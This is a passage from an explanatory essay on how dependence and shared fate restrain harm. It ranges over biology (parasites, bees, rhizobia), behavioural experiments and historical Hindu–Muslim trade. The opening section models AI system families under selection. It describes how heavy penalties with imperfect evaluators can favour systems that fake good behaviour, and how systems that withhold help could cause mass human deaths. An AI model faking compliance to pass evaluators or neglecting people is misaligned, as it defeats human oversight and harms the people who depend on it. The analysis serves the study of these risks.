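Selection as described so far only works against generosity, but *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* describes how dependence on people could favor it. Systems that share software or hardware can all fail at once, and people decide which to restore. Each system either helps people, which reduces its own spread, or puts all its resources into spreading. Helping people also makes them better able to support AI, but every family of systems shares that benefit, including those that never help. Helping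 gives a family an advantage only if people are more likely to restore the systems that helped them.

Suppose such a failure happens in 2 per cent of AI generations, where a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, and helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent. If people restore only helpful systems, and systems can't repair themselves, a family of systems that never helps disappears at the first failure, while one that always helps survives but grows slowly in normal times. The family that grows fastest in the long run has a fifth of its members helping (2 ÷ 10). If people restored systems at random, selection would favour systems that never help, however much they needed people.

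This advantage is easily lost. With the same numbers, selection favours systems that don't help people if people choose correctly which systems to help less than about 86 per cent of the time. Even if people never make a mistake, selection favours such systems once their own capacity for repair reaches about a fifth of what people provide. Systems could reach that point by investing in self-repair, or by becoming so numerous that each receives little of people's limited help. People may also stop being selective. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort and benefits everyone, so each person has an incentive to leave it to others, like the household that could police the lake.

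Heavier penalties don't reliably solve the problem. In another example from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, evaluators misjudge one system in ten, and honest compliance is the best strategy only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's growth. Systems do better by ignoring people if the penalty is below that range, and by faking good behaviour if it is above. Faking works better under heavy penalties because evaluators sometimes punish honest systems by mistake, while a good fake always passes.

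Some help may also be too little to keep people alive. In one set of simulations, with other settings, the systems could partly repair themselves, and the human population could survive in the long run only if more than 32 per cent of systems helped. In 52 per cent of 1,000 runs that differed only in when failures happened, the share of systems that helped rose above that level within ten human generations. Nobody has measured the quantities behind these figures, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

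If the systems can't repair themselves at all, they can't drive people to extinction in this model, even when they help too little. As the human population shrinks, people restore fewer failed systems. The AI population then collapses and does less damage, so people can recover. This doesn't depend on any system foreseeing the collapse and holding back. But the protection begins only after the human population has declined, so a great many people could die first.

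## Shared fate and conflict in living things

Biologists can often measure how much a parasite loses when its host does badly, and can sometimes change that amount, whereas nobody can yet measure how much an AI system would lose if people did badly. A parasite that passes only from a host to its offspring (vertical transmission) leaves no descendants unless its host reproduces, while one that passes between unrelated hosts (horizontal transmission) can do well even if its current host never reproduces. Experimenters can therefore raise or lower a parasite's stake in its host by controlling how it spreads, and see whether its descendants do more or less harm.

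A parasite that spreads horizontally still benefits to some extent from its host's survival. *A kin selection model for the evolution of virulence* explains that damaging the host destroys the parasite's food supply, but rapid growth helps the parasite to spread. Suppose a mild strain infects one new host a week for 20 weeks, reaching 20. A harsher strain infects three a week but kills its host in ten weeks, so it reaches 30. A third infects five a week but kills in three weeks, so it reaches only 15. Selection favours the middle strain, much as the stationary bandit does best with a middling tax rate. *Kin selection and virulence* (1994) adds that when several strains share a host, competition between them increases the damage, as it does between households fishing one lake.

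### Changing how a parasite spreads

In *Selection of Benevolence in a Host-Parasite System*, Bull, Molineux and Rice (1991) studied f1, a virus that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Infected cells grow more slowly but keep dividing, passing the virus to their daughter cells and releasing new virus particles. When the virus could spread only through cell division, the strains that took over were those that slowed the bacteria less. When it could also infect new cells, more harmful strains did better. Viruses limited to spreading through cell division also lost their ability to infect new cells.

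Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, studied helpful algae that live inside *Cassiopea* jellyfish and normally reach new hosts through seawater. They made some of the algae pass from parent to offspring and others spread infectiously. The infectious algae multiplied faster inside the jellyfish and left them at a higher rate, and their hosts grew and reproduced less. These differences appeared after only two rounds of transmission, seven weeks apart, but the experiment was small, with three replicates of each treatment.

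The jellyfish depend heavily on these algae. According to *Host–symbiont plasticity in the upside-down jellyfish Cassiopea xamachana*, a young polyp without algae stays a polyp indefinitely, although it can still bud off copies of itself. This dependence did not protect the jellyfish from the infectious algae, because only the algae's dependence on their hosts affected which algae spread.

Herrera, Schuster and colleagues (2020) found the same result in a much longer experiment, described in *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum*. They kept bacteria inside amoebae for 14 months, or more than 500 bacterial generations. In one treatment, they washed away escaped bacteria every day, so the rest could spread only when an amoeba divided. In the other, they collected escaped bacteria every week, used them to infect fresh amoebae and discarded the old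 hosts. By the end, bacteria from the second treatment roughly halved the growth rate of newly infected amoebae, while those from the first had no measurable effect on it. Most of the genetic change came from variants already present at the start, which may be why the two populations could diverge so far.

The result in plants was more mixed. In *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus*, Pagán, Montes and colleagues (2014) passed three strains of cucumber mosaic virus through thale cress five times, either through the seeds or by infecting new plants. They then infected plants from the original seed stock and measured how much each infection reduced their seed production.

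| Virus strain | Seed lost at the start | After passing through seeds | After infecting new plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fny | 75% | 58% | 74% |
| LS | 76% | 60% | 78% |
| De72 | 68% | 60% | 70% |

Two strains became clearly milder when they passed through seeds, but the smaller drop in the harm De72 caused could have been chance. No strain became more harmful when it spread by infecting new plants, perhaps because the strains had long spread that way. In plants whose ancestors had carried the virus for five generations, infection reduced seed production by only about a third, and Pagán and colleagues attribute part of that improvement to the plants' own evolution. An infection can therefore become less harmful because the host copes better, even if the parasite has not become milder.

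The clearest contrary result comes from M13, a virus that *Virus wars* describes as nearly identical to f1. Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, found that M13 made bacteria grow faster in their growth plates. They transferred the cultures 20 times, and fresh, uninfected bacteria made up none, about 1 per cent, about half or all of the hosts at each transfer, depending on the treatment. The virus that always had to infect fresh bacteria did not measurably change, although it was expected to become the most harmful. Bacteria that evolved alongside the virus grew faster than bacteria that evolved without it. Yet the same viruses slowed the growth of the original bacteria, so adapting to the bacteria they evolved with had made them harmful to others.

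In 15 of the 18 populations that received no fresh bacteria, Shapiro and colleagues could no longer recover any virus. They think daughter cells sometimes failed to inherit it by chance, and no new infections made up for those losses. If so, even a partner that helps its host and depends on it entirely can disappear.

García-Ordóñez and Pagán (2024), in *Vertical and horizontal transmission of plant viruses*, note that most work on whether vertical transmission reduces harm has been theoretical, and the models no longer all agree. In a model by Shillcock, Úbeda and Wild (2023), in *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations*, vertical transmission can make a parasite more harmful when hosts also evolve. *Virulence and Vertically Transmitted Pathogens* traces such disagreements to the models' assumptions, such as whether hosts pay for their immune defences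 all the time or only when ill. In the experiments, a greater stake usually reduced harm or left it unchanged, though the size of the effect varied widely between species. These results are good support for the stake condition.

### How bodies and colonies limit conflict

Your body contains tens of trillions of cells, and almost all of them will die without descendants outside it. They all come from one fertilised egg, so copies of a liver cell's genes can reach the next generation through your eggs or sperm. Starting from a single cell also limits cheating. A mutation that makes cells divide without doing their work can spread within one body, but if it gets into an egg, every cell of the offspring inherits it, leaving no working cells to exploit.

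The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* lacks this protection. Its cells live separately until food runs out, and then thousands crawl together. About a fifth die forming a stalk that holds up the rest, which become spores. Because cells from unrelated lineages can join together, some lineages supply less than their share of the stalk and more than their share of the spores.

Genes in the same animal mostly benefit from the same things, because each of the animal's two copies of a gene normally enters half of its eggs or sperm. A gene can then spread only by helping the animal or its relatives to reproduce. A few genes enter more than half. In house mice, a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype is passed to about 90 per cent of a male carrier's offspring, although males with two copies are sterile if they survive.

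Suppose a mouse normally has ten young, and a fairly inherited gene reaches five of them. A gene that reached 90 per cent of the young but cut their number to six would still reach 5.4 on average, so it would spread. Nearly every other gene in the mouse would reach fewer young as a result, so selection favours variants elsewhere in the genome that restore fair inheritance. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which the many combine to suppress the few.

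Honeybee workers do something similar to each other. They don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker has a relatedness of 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to a son of the queen. If the queen has mated with *n* males in equal measure, the worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is

0.125 + 0.25 ÷ *n*.

A worker's relatedness to another worker's son is 0.375 if their queen mated with one male, which is more than her relatedness to the queen's son (0.25). If the queen mated with ten males, it is 0.15, which is less. Honeybee queens mate with about a dozen males, so selection favours workers that lay eggs themselves but also favours workers that eat the eggs of others, which is called policing. If policing destroys 98 per cent of worker-laid eggs, a worker's relatedness to her own son (0.5) multiplied by his egg's chance of escaping (0.02) is only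 0.01, and she passes on more of her genes by helping to raise the queen's young. Only around one honeybee worker in a thousand has active ovaries while the queen is alive.

*Enforced Altruism in Insect Societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared honeybees with nine species of wasp. In colonies with a queen, fewer workers laid eggs where workers were less closely related, the opposite of what we would expect if relatedness alone kept workers from laying. Policing was more effective where relatedness was lower, and fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective. Higher relatedness went with fewer laying workers only in colonies that had lost their queen, where policing breaks down.

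The comparison covers only ten species, and Wenseleers and Ratnieks didn't alter the policing themselves, so some other difference between the species might explain part of the pattern. But the pattern fits the arithmetic well. Relatedness gives workers a stake in the colony, which is probably why insect societies evolved, yet workers with a moderate stake and strict enforcement were more restrained than workers with a larger stake and little enforcement. Maintaining that restraint also involves harm, since the workers destroy each other's offspring.

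### Conflict when almost everything is shared

Cancer cells almost always die with the body they kill. They spread anyway, because the cells that divide fastest soon outnumber the rest, while the body's death may be years away. Damaged cells self-destruct and the immune system kills many of those that don't, so no animal relies on shared fate alone to restrain its cells. A few cancers outlive their hosts by spreading to new ones. Tasmanian devils pass on a deadly facial tumour by biting each other, and a venereal tumour of dogs has survived its first host by thousands of years.

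Some stretches of DNA, called transposons, copy themselves into new places in the genome, and their remains make up nearly half of human DNA. *Models of Parasite Virulence* (1996) calls them selfish because they spread like parasites within the host, but also self-restrained because they exploit it prudently. They pass mainly from parent to offspring, so one that copied itself so much that it harmed its carriers would usually die out with them. *Kin selection and virulence* points out that this kind of parasitism can arise even in groups that never exchange members, which is a problem for theories of how the first cells held together.

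Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, can't live outside it. Plants usually inherit them only through the seed parent, so pollen rarely passes on mitochondrial genes. In many plants, mitochondrial genes prevent pollen production, which helps those genes if the plant then makes a few more seeds. Genes in the nucleus, which pollen does carry, often restore pollen production. The mitochondria depend completely on the plant's survival but gain nothing when it reproduces through pollen, and the conflict is confined to pollen production.

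A fetus that kills its mother early in pregnancy dies with her, but David Haig argued in *Genetic Conflicts in Human Pregnancy* (1993) that natural selection should still favor fetal genes that take more from her than is best for her own genes. Suppose extra nourishment benefits the fetus by 10 but harms the mother's later children by 15 in total. A gene in the mother is equally likely to be in each child, so it leaves more copies if she withholds the food. A gene in the fetus has only a one-in-two chance of being in a full sibling, so the loss of 15 counts as 7.5, and the gene leaves more copies if the fetus gets the food. If the later children have a different father, the genes that the fetus inherited from its own father lose nothing.

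Haig found signs of this conflict in the body. Cells from the placenta invade the arteries that supply it and widen them, so the mother's body can't easily reduce the flow. The placenta also releases hormones that weaken the effect of her insulin, which keeps more sugar in her blood. Her body responds by making more insulin, and if it can't make enough, she can develop diabetes during pregnancy. Haig also proposed that a poorly nourished fetus gains when the placenta raises the mother's blood pressure, as happens in pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication. That is harder to establish, because the high blood pressure could be a symptom of a failing placenta. The conflict he described is mostly over how much the fetus gets, since both sides lose if the pregnancy fails.

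### Penalties for a partner that stops helping

Soybeans house bacteria called rhizobia in nodules, which are small swellings on their roots. The bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Several strains often share one plant, so a strain that stopped supplying nitrogen could save energy and still be fed by a plant that the others kept healthy.

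Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Host Sanctions and the Legume–Rhizobium Mutualism*, forced ordinary rhizobia to cheat by replacing the air around the nodules with argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria with no nitrogen to convert. They did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's roots and to single nodules. The bacteria that supplied no nitrogen reproduced about half as much as those that did. A plant starved of nitrogen might feed all of its bacteria badly, so the tests on part of a plant are the most informative. In those tests the rest of the roots still had nitrogen, and the plants treated the unproductive nodules worse than the others. Kiers and colleagues also found signs that less oxygen was reaching the unproductive nodules, which would slow the bacteria's growth.

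This sanction works because the plant controls something the bacteria need and can withhold it from individual nodules. The plant doesn't have to recognise a cheat or intend to punish it. Mohseni uses this experiment to argue more generally that sanctions require leverage. If the bacteria had another source of energy and oxygen inside the nodule, the plant could do little to them. The plant also sanctions each nodule as a whole, so when two strains share one, a cheat can benefit from the other strain's work.

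One partner can also use this sort of control to exploit the other. Some single-celled organisms contain living algae that make sugar from sunlight. In *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, Lowe, Minter and colleagues found that as the light grew stronger, the partnership became more beneficial for the host and more harmful to the algae. They concluded that the partnership rests on exploitation by the host, not on mutual benefit. Biologists rarely check whether the smaller partner gains, so some of the best-known partnerships in nature may be less mutual than they look.

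### When a partner is no longer needed

An organism's inability to leave a partnership is also poor evidence that it has gained from it. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* describes how the biologist Kwang Jeon kept a culture of amoebae that bacteria had accidentally infected. At first the infected amoebae were smaller, grew more slowly and starved more easily, and some died. Five years later they grew normally with just as many bacteria inside them, but Jeon found that they could no longer live without the bacteria. The amoebae had done well before the infection, so their dependence alone gives no reason to think they ended up above their no-interaction baseline.

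Mitochondria descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell well over a billion years ago. Most of their genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus or disappeared, and human mitochondria have only 37 left. Mohseni points out that this transfer put the host in control. He makes a similar point about domestication, in which people gained substantial influence over the breeding and care of plants and animals. Both relationships have lasted a long time, although one side has more control than the other.

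Even the partnership between a cell and its mitochondria can end. *Monocercomonoides* is a single-celled organism that lives in the gut of chinchillas, where there is very little oxygen. In *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle*, Karnkowska, Vacek and colleagues (2016) searched its genome and found none of the genes that mitochondria normally require. Its relatives and their common ancestors had mitochondria, so its lineage must have lost them.

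*Monocercomonoides* has no mitochondria and gets its energy by breaking down food elsewhere in the cell. Many other microbes in places without oxygen do the same but still keep shrunken mitochondria, whose one remaining essential job is usually to help make the clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins need. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes that allowed this job to be done elsewhere in the cell, and their mitochondria then had nothing left to contribute. The shrunken mitochondria of other microbes suggest that a partner can lose most of its usefulness and still survive, as long as it does one essential job that nothing else can do.

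An individual can lose its value to a group that still needs others like it. Stewart and colleagues describe *Megaponera* ants, which help nestmates injured in raids on termites. The ants don't help workers that are too old or too badly hurt, although these workers are just as closely related to the rest of the colony.

### Genes and agents that plan

These cases involve no decisions. Natural selection spreads whatever has left more descendants so far, even if it will later cause a loss that no earlier generation has met. A cancer cell can't detect that the body will die. A person in its position would see the danger and have a strong reason to stop, so cancer is weak evidence that a planning agent would destroy a partner it needs.

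The losses and gains also have different units. In natural selection they are measured in descendants, while people may care about money or well-being. A honeybee worker that dies defending the hive may pass on more of her genes through her relatives, but a person who understood that calculation could still see no reason to die for such a gain. People and other planning agents may therefore be less restrained from harming one another than their shared genes or shared descendants would suggest. They may also be more restrained, if they care about someone in whom they have no genetic stake.

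The calculation of who bears a loss carries over better to other kinds of agents, because it doesn't depend on how their behaviour arises. It applies to households on a crowded lake, strains of bacteria that share a host, and the versions of an AI system that developers choose to copy.

Planning can also weaken restraint, because an agent that plans can deliberately end its dependence on another. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* depended on mitochondria for more than a billion years before acquiring a substitute by accident. A pump company that resents depending on one workshop for seals can start training a second supplier this week, keep paying the workshop on time until the new seals arrive, and then stop.

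## Experiments and surveys with people

In *Mutual Cooperation Gives You a Stake in Your Partner's Welfare*, Pleasant and Barclay tested the prediction that people care less about what happens to a partner once they have found a substitute. Players in their game could secretly save a partner from dropping out.

### Saving a partner in secret

Pairs of strangers played five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma online. Each player earned 4 cents if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player lost 2 cents and the other gained 8. Some players then learned that their partner had only a 10 per cent chance of staying in the game. They could pay a few cents to raise that chance to 90 per cent, and if the partner dropped out, the game ended for both. Other players could pay to add 7 cents to their partner's earnings, which brought the helper nothing. The partner never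 heard about either offer.

Paying 5 cents to save a partner was worthwhile if the two would then cooperate for at least two more rounds, but not if the partner always defected. Two rounds of cooperation would earn the helper 8 cents, and saving the partner raised the chance of earning that money by 80 percentage points, which was worth 6.4 cents.

The first experiment had 478 participants and the second had 592. About half made the decision with real money, and the rest only said what they would do. The table shows how many paid real money, among pairs that had either cooperated in all five rounds or defected in all five.

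| Earlier rounds | Experiment | Paid to keep the partner in the game | Paid to raise the partner's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperated | First | 27 of 33 (82%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| Both always cooperated | Second | 39 of 41 (95%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |
| Both always defected | First | 11 of 28 (39%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| Both always defected | Second | 16 of 30 (53%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |

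When the payment kept a cooperative partner in the game, the odds of paying were about four times as high in the first experiment, and nine times as high in the second, as when it did not. The groups were small, so the first ratio could be barely above 1, and the second could be below 2 or above 40. For partners who always defected, the differences could be due to chance. Pleasant and Barclay also predicted that keeping the partner in the game would matter more when the partner was cooperative. The two experiments combined show this clearly, but neither does alone.

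In the second experiment, people in another group each played a gambling game alone and could pay to keep another solo player in that player's own game. They had nothing to gain by paying, yet 37 of 54 (69 per cent) did. So much of the helping in these experiments was probably ordinary kindness that cost very little, and having a stake in a cooperative partner raised the share who helped from 69 to 95 per cent.

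However, when hypothetical answers are included, players were more willing to save even an uncooperative partner than to add to that partner's earnings, by 61 to 40 per cent in the first experiment and 75 to 46 per cent in the second. Some of these pairs had cooperated once or twice, so the partner may still have been somewhat valuable to the player. Being thrown out of a game may also seem worse than missing out on 7 cents.

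Pleasant and Barclay couldn't randomly assign people to cooperative pairs, and friendly people are more likely to end up in one. They therefore looked only at players who had cooperated in the first round, when players didn't yet know what their partner would do. In the first experiment, 83 per cent of those in cooperative pairs paid to keep their partner in the game, compared with 53 per cent of those in other pairs. When the payment only raised the partner's earnings, the figures were 49 and 41 per cent. If personality explained the difference, the gap would probably have been similar in both cases.

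A third experiment varied how replaceable the partner was. If the partner dropped out, the player would continue with someone new, and the screen showed whether that person had cooperated or defected in an earlier game. Barclay reports that people were less willing to save their partner when a cooperator was available than when the only replacement was a defector or there was no replacement. His model predicts this for secret help.

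Letting a partner drop out to save 5 cents is a mild form of destructive harm by neglect, but someone who would do that might still refuse to push a partner out for a profit. Barclay concludes that players valued their partner's presence and not their partner's payoff. This accurately describes their incentives, and it fits the idea that people with a stake in a partner have more reason to prevent the partner's ruin than the partner's poverty. But more than half of the players with a fully cooperative partner paid to raise that partner's earnings anyway.

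### Asking people about shared fate

Researchers can rarely set people's stakes outside the laboratory, so they ask people about them. In a common questionnaire, people rate statements from 1 to 7. "My neighborhood and I rise and fall together" measures perceived shared fate, and "When my neighborhood succeeds, I feel good" measures emotional shared fate. *Measuring perceived fitness interdependence between humans and non-humans* adapted the questionnaire to wild species, from oaks to yellowjackets, and tested it on 651 American adults. People answered the final five questions fairly consistently, with a reliability of 0.79 out of a possible 1. Consistent answers don't show that someone who feels tied to deer actually depends on them.

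Pleasant and Barclay's players answered similar questions after the game. Those who had cooperated with their partner in more rounds felt more interdependent, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.56 in the two experiments. Among players who cooperated in the first round, those who ended up in a cooperative pair felt much more interdependent, so people seem to notice when they have a real stake. But the questionnaire evidently measures goodwill as well as dependence, because the solo players who paid to help a stranger also reported more interdependence than those who didn't, although nothing that happened to the stranger could affect them.

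Guevara Beltran, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 1,006 people, most of them in Europe, 14 times between March and August 2020. Between 17 and 38 per cent missed each later survey. People rated how willing they would be to take in a neighbour for a week if the neighbour's home became unlivable, and whether it was right to help a neighbour in need. They answered the same questions about someone from another country. At the start, they rated the principle of helping neighbours 5.6 out of 7 on average, but their willingness to take one in averaged 3.1.

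The pandemic made neighbours depend on each other for help while also putting them at risk of infecting each other. Over six months, people agreed more strongly that their own fate was tied to their neighbourhood's, but their willingness to help neighbours fell slightly. This suggests that shared fate was not the main influence on helping. Willingness to take in a neighbour fell more where infections were common, so fear of infection may have outweighed the sense of shared fate.

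People who perceived little shared fate with their neighbours became less willing to take a neighbour in, while those who perceived a lot stayed about as willing as before. People were also slightly more willing in surveys where they reported more shared fate than they usually did. In contrast, agreement that it is right to help foreigners in need rose among people who perceived little shared fate with humanity, but did not clearly rise among those who perceived a lot.

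These associations don't show that shared fate caused the willingness to help. A warm-hearted person may give high ratings on both kinds of question. Comparing people with themselves over time controls for lasting differences in character, but a good week could still raise both ratings. Helping could also create the feeling of shared fate. De Dreu, Gross and Romano (2023), in *Group Formation and the Evolution of Human Social Organization*, suggest that people's reported identification with a group may often be a result of cooperation rather than its cause.

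Guevara Beltran and colleagues also used only two of the questionnaire's six questions, and chose them because they correlated most strongly with measures of helping in the first survey. That probably makes the association look stronger than it is. They didn't register their predictions in advance, and nobody in the study actually had to take in a neighbour.

### Common goals between hostile groups

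In the summer of 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues brought 22 boys, most of them eleven years old, to a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They split the boys into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, which spent about a week apart and then competed in a tournament for medals and pocketknives. The groups burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Bringing them together for meals and films didn't reduce the hostility, and some of the meals ended in food fights.

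The staff then created problems that neither group could solve alone. The camp's water supply failed and all the boys had to search for the fault. They pooled their money to rent a film, and together they pulled a truck that wouldn't start. After several of these tasks, the name-calling mostly stopped. When the staff asked the boys again who their friends were, Eagles made up about 36 per cent of the Rattlers' choices, up from about 6 per cent, and Rattlers made up about 23 per cent of the Eagles' choices, up from about 8 per cent.

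Sherif had no comparison camp in which the boys spent the same days without common goals, so some of the hostility might have faded anyway. The staff had also done a lot to cause it. *The Lost Boys* (2018), by the psychologist Gina Perry, draws on the archives to describe an earlier camp, in 1953, where the boys had made friends before Sherif divided them. The staff tried to provoke a fight with tricks that each group was supposed to blame on the other. The boys worked out that the adults were responsible and stayed friends, and Sherif abandoned the study. Robbers Cave therefore suggests that needing each other's help can reduce hostility that adults have encouraged, but it involved only one pair of groups and is weak evidence about hostility with deeper causes.

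Studies in schools provide better evidence that common goals improve relations. In 2008, Cary Roseth, David Johnson and Roger Johnson combined 148 studies of more than 17,000 young adolescents. Pupils got on better when they worked towards shared goals than when they competed or worked alone, though most of them weren't enemies to begin with.

At a 1949 camp, Sherif had also reduced hostility by having the two groups play as one team against outsiders. He didn't recommend this method, because it could replace a small conflict with a larger one. War may have a similar effect. Guevara Beltran and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people who were exposed to wartime violence cooperated more in economic games, but only with members of their own group.

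### Lying for a partner

In 2015, Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi published an experiment in which two players could cooperate by cheating the experimenters. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number to a partner, who then rolled another die in private and also reported a number. If the two reported numbers matched, the experimenters paid both players, with higher numbers earning more. Otherwise, neither player got anything.

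Honest pairs would report a match about 17 per cent of the time, since the second die has a one-in-six chance of matching the first. The pairs reported one about 82 per cent of the time. People who rolled both dice themselves and kept the money reported matches about 55 per cent of the time, so they also lied often, but less than the pairs did. Pairs lied most when both players gained equally from a match, and less when either player had less to gain.

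A player's stake in the partner can't fully explain the difference, because people playing alone could also gain by lying. Those in pairs could tell themselves they were lying to help their partner, and refusing would have cost the partner money. Loyalty to the partner may therefore have made it easier to cheat the experimenters. The two players could also share the blame.

In a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments on joint dishonesty, with nearly 11,000 participants in total, Margarita Leib and colleagues found that people lied less when it hurt a third party. Weisel and Shalvi's result therefore probably overstates how readily pairs would cheat an identifiable person, since lying in their experiment took money from a research budget and didn't seem to hurt anyone in the room. Participants in the meta-analysis also lied more when their partners did, and lying increased as the task went on.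 A longer relationship might therefore make partners more willing to harm outsiders, even as it gives them more reason to be honest with each other.

### When the victim can destroy the money

In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. According to De Dreu and colleagues, people give 28 per cent on average, and 63 per cent of people give something. In an ultimatum game, the stranger can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues found in a 2004 meta-analysis that the average offer was about 40 per cent. These averages come from different studies, but in 1994 Robert Forsythe and colleagues compared the two games directly and also found that people offered more when the stranger could reject it.

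This protection depends on people being willing to lose money to punish someone. A responder who wanted only money would accept 1 per cent of the total, because rejecting it would leave them with nothing. But many people reject low offers, and proposers who expect this have a reason to offer more.

The power-to-take game resembles theft more closely. In the version that Ronald Bosman and Frans van Winden published in 2002, both players first earned money by doing a task. One player, the taker, then chose what percentage of the other's earnings to take. The victim could destroy any part of their own earnings before the taker collected.

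If the victim has earned 100 and the taker demands 60, destroying all of it costs the victim 40 and the taker 60. If the taker demands 90, destroying it costs the victim only 10 and the taker 90. The more the taker demands, the less the victim loses by taking revenge.

Takers demanded a little under 60 per cent of victims' earnings on average, even though victims could respond by destroying the money. About a fifth of the victims destroyed some of their earnings, and most of those destroyed everything. Angrier victims were more likely to do so. Because every victim could destroy the money, the experiment can't show how much more takers would have demanded from people who couldn't. The comparison between the dictator and ultimatum games is better evidence that the threat reduces taking.

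The victim loses much of this power when someone else can take their place. Urs Fischbacher, Christina Fong and Ernst Fehr changed the ultimatum game so that two or more responders could accept the same offer, but only one would get the money. Responders accepted much lower offers, and proposers offered less. A responder who rejected a low offer could no longer be sure of punishing the proposer, because a rival might accept it. The proposer still needed a responder to accept, but it could be any of them, as with the countries that could all make the same chip.

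Greater dependence may sometimes make the stronger side more helpful. In *Asymmetric dependence and its effect on helping behaviour in work groups*, the more powerful of two co-workers unexpectedly offered more help when the other was more dependent on them. The proposed explanation is that a request from someone in great need creates tension that people can relieve by helping. But helping a colleague with a task is different from giving up income, so this result doesn't show that a dependent worker would get better pay.

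### Larger sums and longer relationships

A person who pays 5 cents to save a partner might not pay $5,000. On the British television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both chose to split, they shared it. If only one chose to steal, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) studied these choices for jackpots that averaged over $20,000. Contestants chose to split a little more than half the time, and more often when the jackpot was small by the show's standards. Many people evidently pass up a chance to steal even when a lot of money is at stake. But the contestants were on television and were unlikely to play together again, so we can infer little from their choices about how they would have treated a partner they needed.

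People may also forgo revenge when it would cost them a large sum. In 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues reported ultimatum games in villages in northeast India, where the largest amount was worth many months' pay. As the amounts grew, people became less likely to reject a low share, and at the highest amount almost nobody did. Experiments played for a few dollars may therefore exaggerate how well a weaker side that depends on shared income for its livelihood can protect itself by threatening to destroy that income.

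Most of these experiments lasted no more than an hour or two. Participants had no time to find another partner, save enough to survive a dispute or make themselves less dependent, as the pump company could by training a second supplier. The experimenter also fixed the rules, so the stronger player couldn't disarm the weaker one first. Outside the laboratory, a taker might prevent the victim from destroying the money and then take all of it. Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo came closer to ordinary life by giving Israeli voters stocks to trade for several weeks before an election. Experiments can't directly test whether dependence prevents the most serious harm, because no ethics committee would let participants ruin or kill each other.

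## Trade, coercion and violence within societies

Neighbours who trade peacefully may have been friendly before they began trading. The most informative studies of riots, expulsions and forced labour therefore rely on places where one group was more or less useful to another because of something the inhabitants didn't choose, such as the shape of a coastline or a change in religious law.

### Hindus and Muslims in India's old ports

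From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims dominated shipping between India and the Middle East. The yearly pilgrimage to Mecca created an enormous textile market there, and only Muslims could take part. In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, Jha (2013) argues that this made Hindus and Muslims in India's ports unusually valuable to each other, and that those towns stayed more peaceful for centuries after the trade ended.

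His argument starts from a town of locals and outsiders, where the outsiders can more easily move away. If both groups sell the same thing, being able to leave makes an outsider a better target, because a strong local who attacks him can take his property and may also drive a competitor out of town. If the outsider supplies something that locals can't, being able to leave protects him, because driving him away would make what he supplies scarcer and more expensive.

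Supplying something different does not protect a group if others can seize or copy it. A mob can take over a warehouse, and apprentices can learn a craft. Hindus could copy the Muslims' overland trade by having a different merchant cover each stretch of the road, but nobody could divide a sea voyage that way or seize a network built on the pilgrimage to Mecca. The gains also had to be shared, because a few outsiders with a monopoly might become rich enough to be worth robbing. Any Muslim, including a recent convert, could join the pilgrimage trade, and competition among Muslim traders gave local people better prices.

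Jha identified 59 medieval ports and counted Hindu–Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950.

| Towns | Number | Had at least one riot | Average number of riots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval ports | 59 | 10% | 0.14 |
| Towns that weren't medieval ports | 476 | 42% | 1.12 |
| Those with natural harbours | 53 | 17% | 0.93 |

He estimates that, among the 248 towns with full records, medieval ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns and were roughly 25 percentage points less likely to have any. The ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, so we would usually expect more violence there.

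The towns with natural harbours are the closest comparison, because they too could have become ports, and the raw difference between them and the ports is much smaller. Six of the 59 ports had a riot, compared with nine of the 53 harbour towns, which could easily be chance. The average number of riots per town differs more, but the spread of Jha's figures implies that a single harbour town had about 40 of that group's 49 riots. Without that town, the harbour towns would average 0.17 riots, barely more than the ports. Jha's regressions, which also adjust for features such as location and distance from rivers, do show a clear difference. Even among 89 towns within 100 kilometres of the coast, medieval ports were about 19 percentage points less likely to have had a riot.

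Muslim traders might have chosen towns where people were already tolerant. To deal with this, Jha estimated the effect using only the differences in port status that natural harbours can explain. The results point the same way, but none of the estimates for whether a town ever had a riot is precise enough to rule out no effect. Many old ports were also small, obscure towns, where newspapers and officials may have missed riots.

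By the early eighteenth century, Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of the sea trade, and silt later closed some harbours. Yet the 13 medieval ports that silted up had about the same reduction in riots as the other medieval ports, while towns that were overseas ports in 1907 had no reduction. So peace in the medieval ports in 1900 can't have depended on what people then gained from Muslim shipping. Jha thinks it depended on customs and organisations built up while the trade lasted.

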